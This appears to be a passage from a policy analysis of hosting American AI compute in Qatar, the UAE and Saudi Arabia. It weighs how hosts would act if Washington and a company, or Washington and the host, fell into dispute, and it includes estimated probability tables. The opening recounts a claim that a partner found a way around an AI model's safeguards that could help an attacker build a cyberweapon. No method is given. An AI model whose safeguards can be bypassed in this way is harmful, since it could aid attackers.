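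The two sides disagreed about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help an attacker build a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to the lack of a fair and open procedure, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

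Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that support military intelligence in countries such as China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce plausibly has the general authority but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

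If Fable had been running on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the chips could not have run it for 18 days, even with a willing host and full power. The order might have hurt a Gulf site more than one in Texas. A company that could sort its staff by nationality could have let Americans in Texas keep working, but most customers and technicians in the Gulf are foreign nationals. A Gulf customer might also have waited longer, since Commerce restored access to approved partners first.

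An owner-friendly host lets the company decide what its chips do, while a Washington-friendly host does what the US government asks, which might include cutting off the company's customers or electricity. One host can be both as long as the company and the government agree. In June they disagreed, and a host that received a request from each could have satisfied only one.

The government had reasons that a company may not weigh enough, such as the danger of a model helping foreign hackers. But a company also has reason to fear an order that arrives on a Friday evening with no explanation of the threat. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

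President Trump created another conflict of this kind on 20 November, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said China would "take all of them", according to Daly and Cooper's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) counts $153 billion of planned projects in the region that now face this added risk. Three days later the Commerce Department announced the approval of 300,000 chips for Qatar, two thirds of them for data centres that American companies operate. The administration could therefore tax an American company for a data centre whose chips it had approved.

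Treaty allies would be no safer from this risk. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump also said he would not allow a planned data centre in Finland, a NATO member. A rich Gulf host could offset a tax with cheaper power or rent, but it could do nothing about a ban.

A host can do even less about an order like the one in June. An American company that kept running forbidden work in Riyadh would risk large fines, and its executives could go to prison. It would also depend completely on the Saudi government for protection, which would give that government great power over it. The company's remedies are in Washington, where it can negotiate, sue or ask for a licence. It can also prepare by learning to separate users and staff by nationality, so that such an order doesn't force it to shut everything down.

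If the company had only a 10 percent chance of continuing the forbidden work, no host could raise the chance of using the compute above 10 percent. Within that limit, the best host for the owner would be Saudi Arabia, then the UAE, then Qatar, because Saudi Arabia is the most likely to refuse an American request and Qatar the least. Washington would prefer the reverse order.

### Case 3, continued: Washington falls out with the host

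The host's choice matters more if Washington's dispute is with the host itself. Suppose investigators trace smuggled chips to a warehouse in Dubai, and the Commerce Department lets G42's permission lapse in April 2027. Washington then tells American companies to stop serving Emirati agencies from their clusters in the UAE. The UAE replies that if its agencies lose service, it won't let anyone else use the machines. OpenAI has done nothing wrong, but it can't obey both governments.

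Opponents of the Gulf deals would probably urge Washington to be firm. On the day of the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to giving chips to G42 without licences and said that Trump had made $263 million from Sheikh Tahnoun's investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). A quarrel with Saudi Arabia could start over air bases instead, and one with Qatar over its contacts with Iran or Hamas.

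The host could let the company continue its own work, stop it from removing the chips until Washington relented, or take over the site. Blocking the chips' removal is the most tempting option because the host could call it temporary and would gain bargaining power. The company's best remedy is to prepare for such a quarrel beforehand. It could ask Commerce for a licence that would stay valid if the host lost its status, and ask the host for a fixed period to finish its work and leave. Commerce already accepted the idea of a transition period in November, when it gave data centres with Chinese customers 90 days to obtain licences.

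| Host | Stays willing | Owner keeps control | Site works | Compute usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 75–90% | 70–90% | 75–90% | 54% (39–73%) |
| UAE | 55–80% | 70–90% | 85–95% | 49% (33–68%) |
| Saudi Arabia | 45–75% | 50–75% | 85–95% | 34% (19–53%) |

The chance of keeping control is lower than in the other cases because the American operator might have to obey an order from Washington to stop. Qatar ranks first because it is least able to withstand a long quarrel with the country that protects it. The UAE is second because it has more to bargain with, including a national AI company that could run a seized site. Saudi Arabia ranks last because it has resisted Washington before, and in 1973 it used an American company to do so.

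The UAE would move ahead if it were still waiting for most of its chips when the quarrel began, because seizing a small first cluster would then mean losing a much larger one. If the prospect of that loss raised its willingness to 80 percent, the result would rise to 58 percent.

In the third case overall, Qatar is the best host for an owner, followed by the UAE and then Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's readiness to refuse Washington helps an American company very little, because the company must itself obey US law, and it does much more harm when Saudi Arabia is a party to the dispute.
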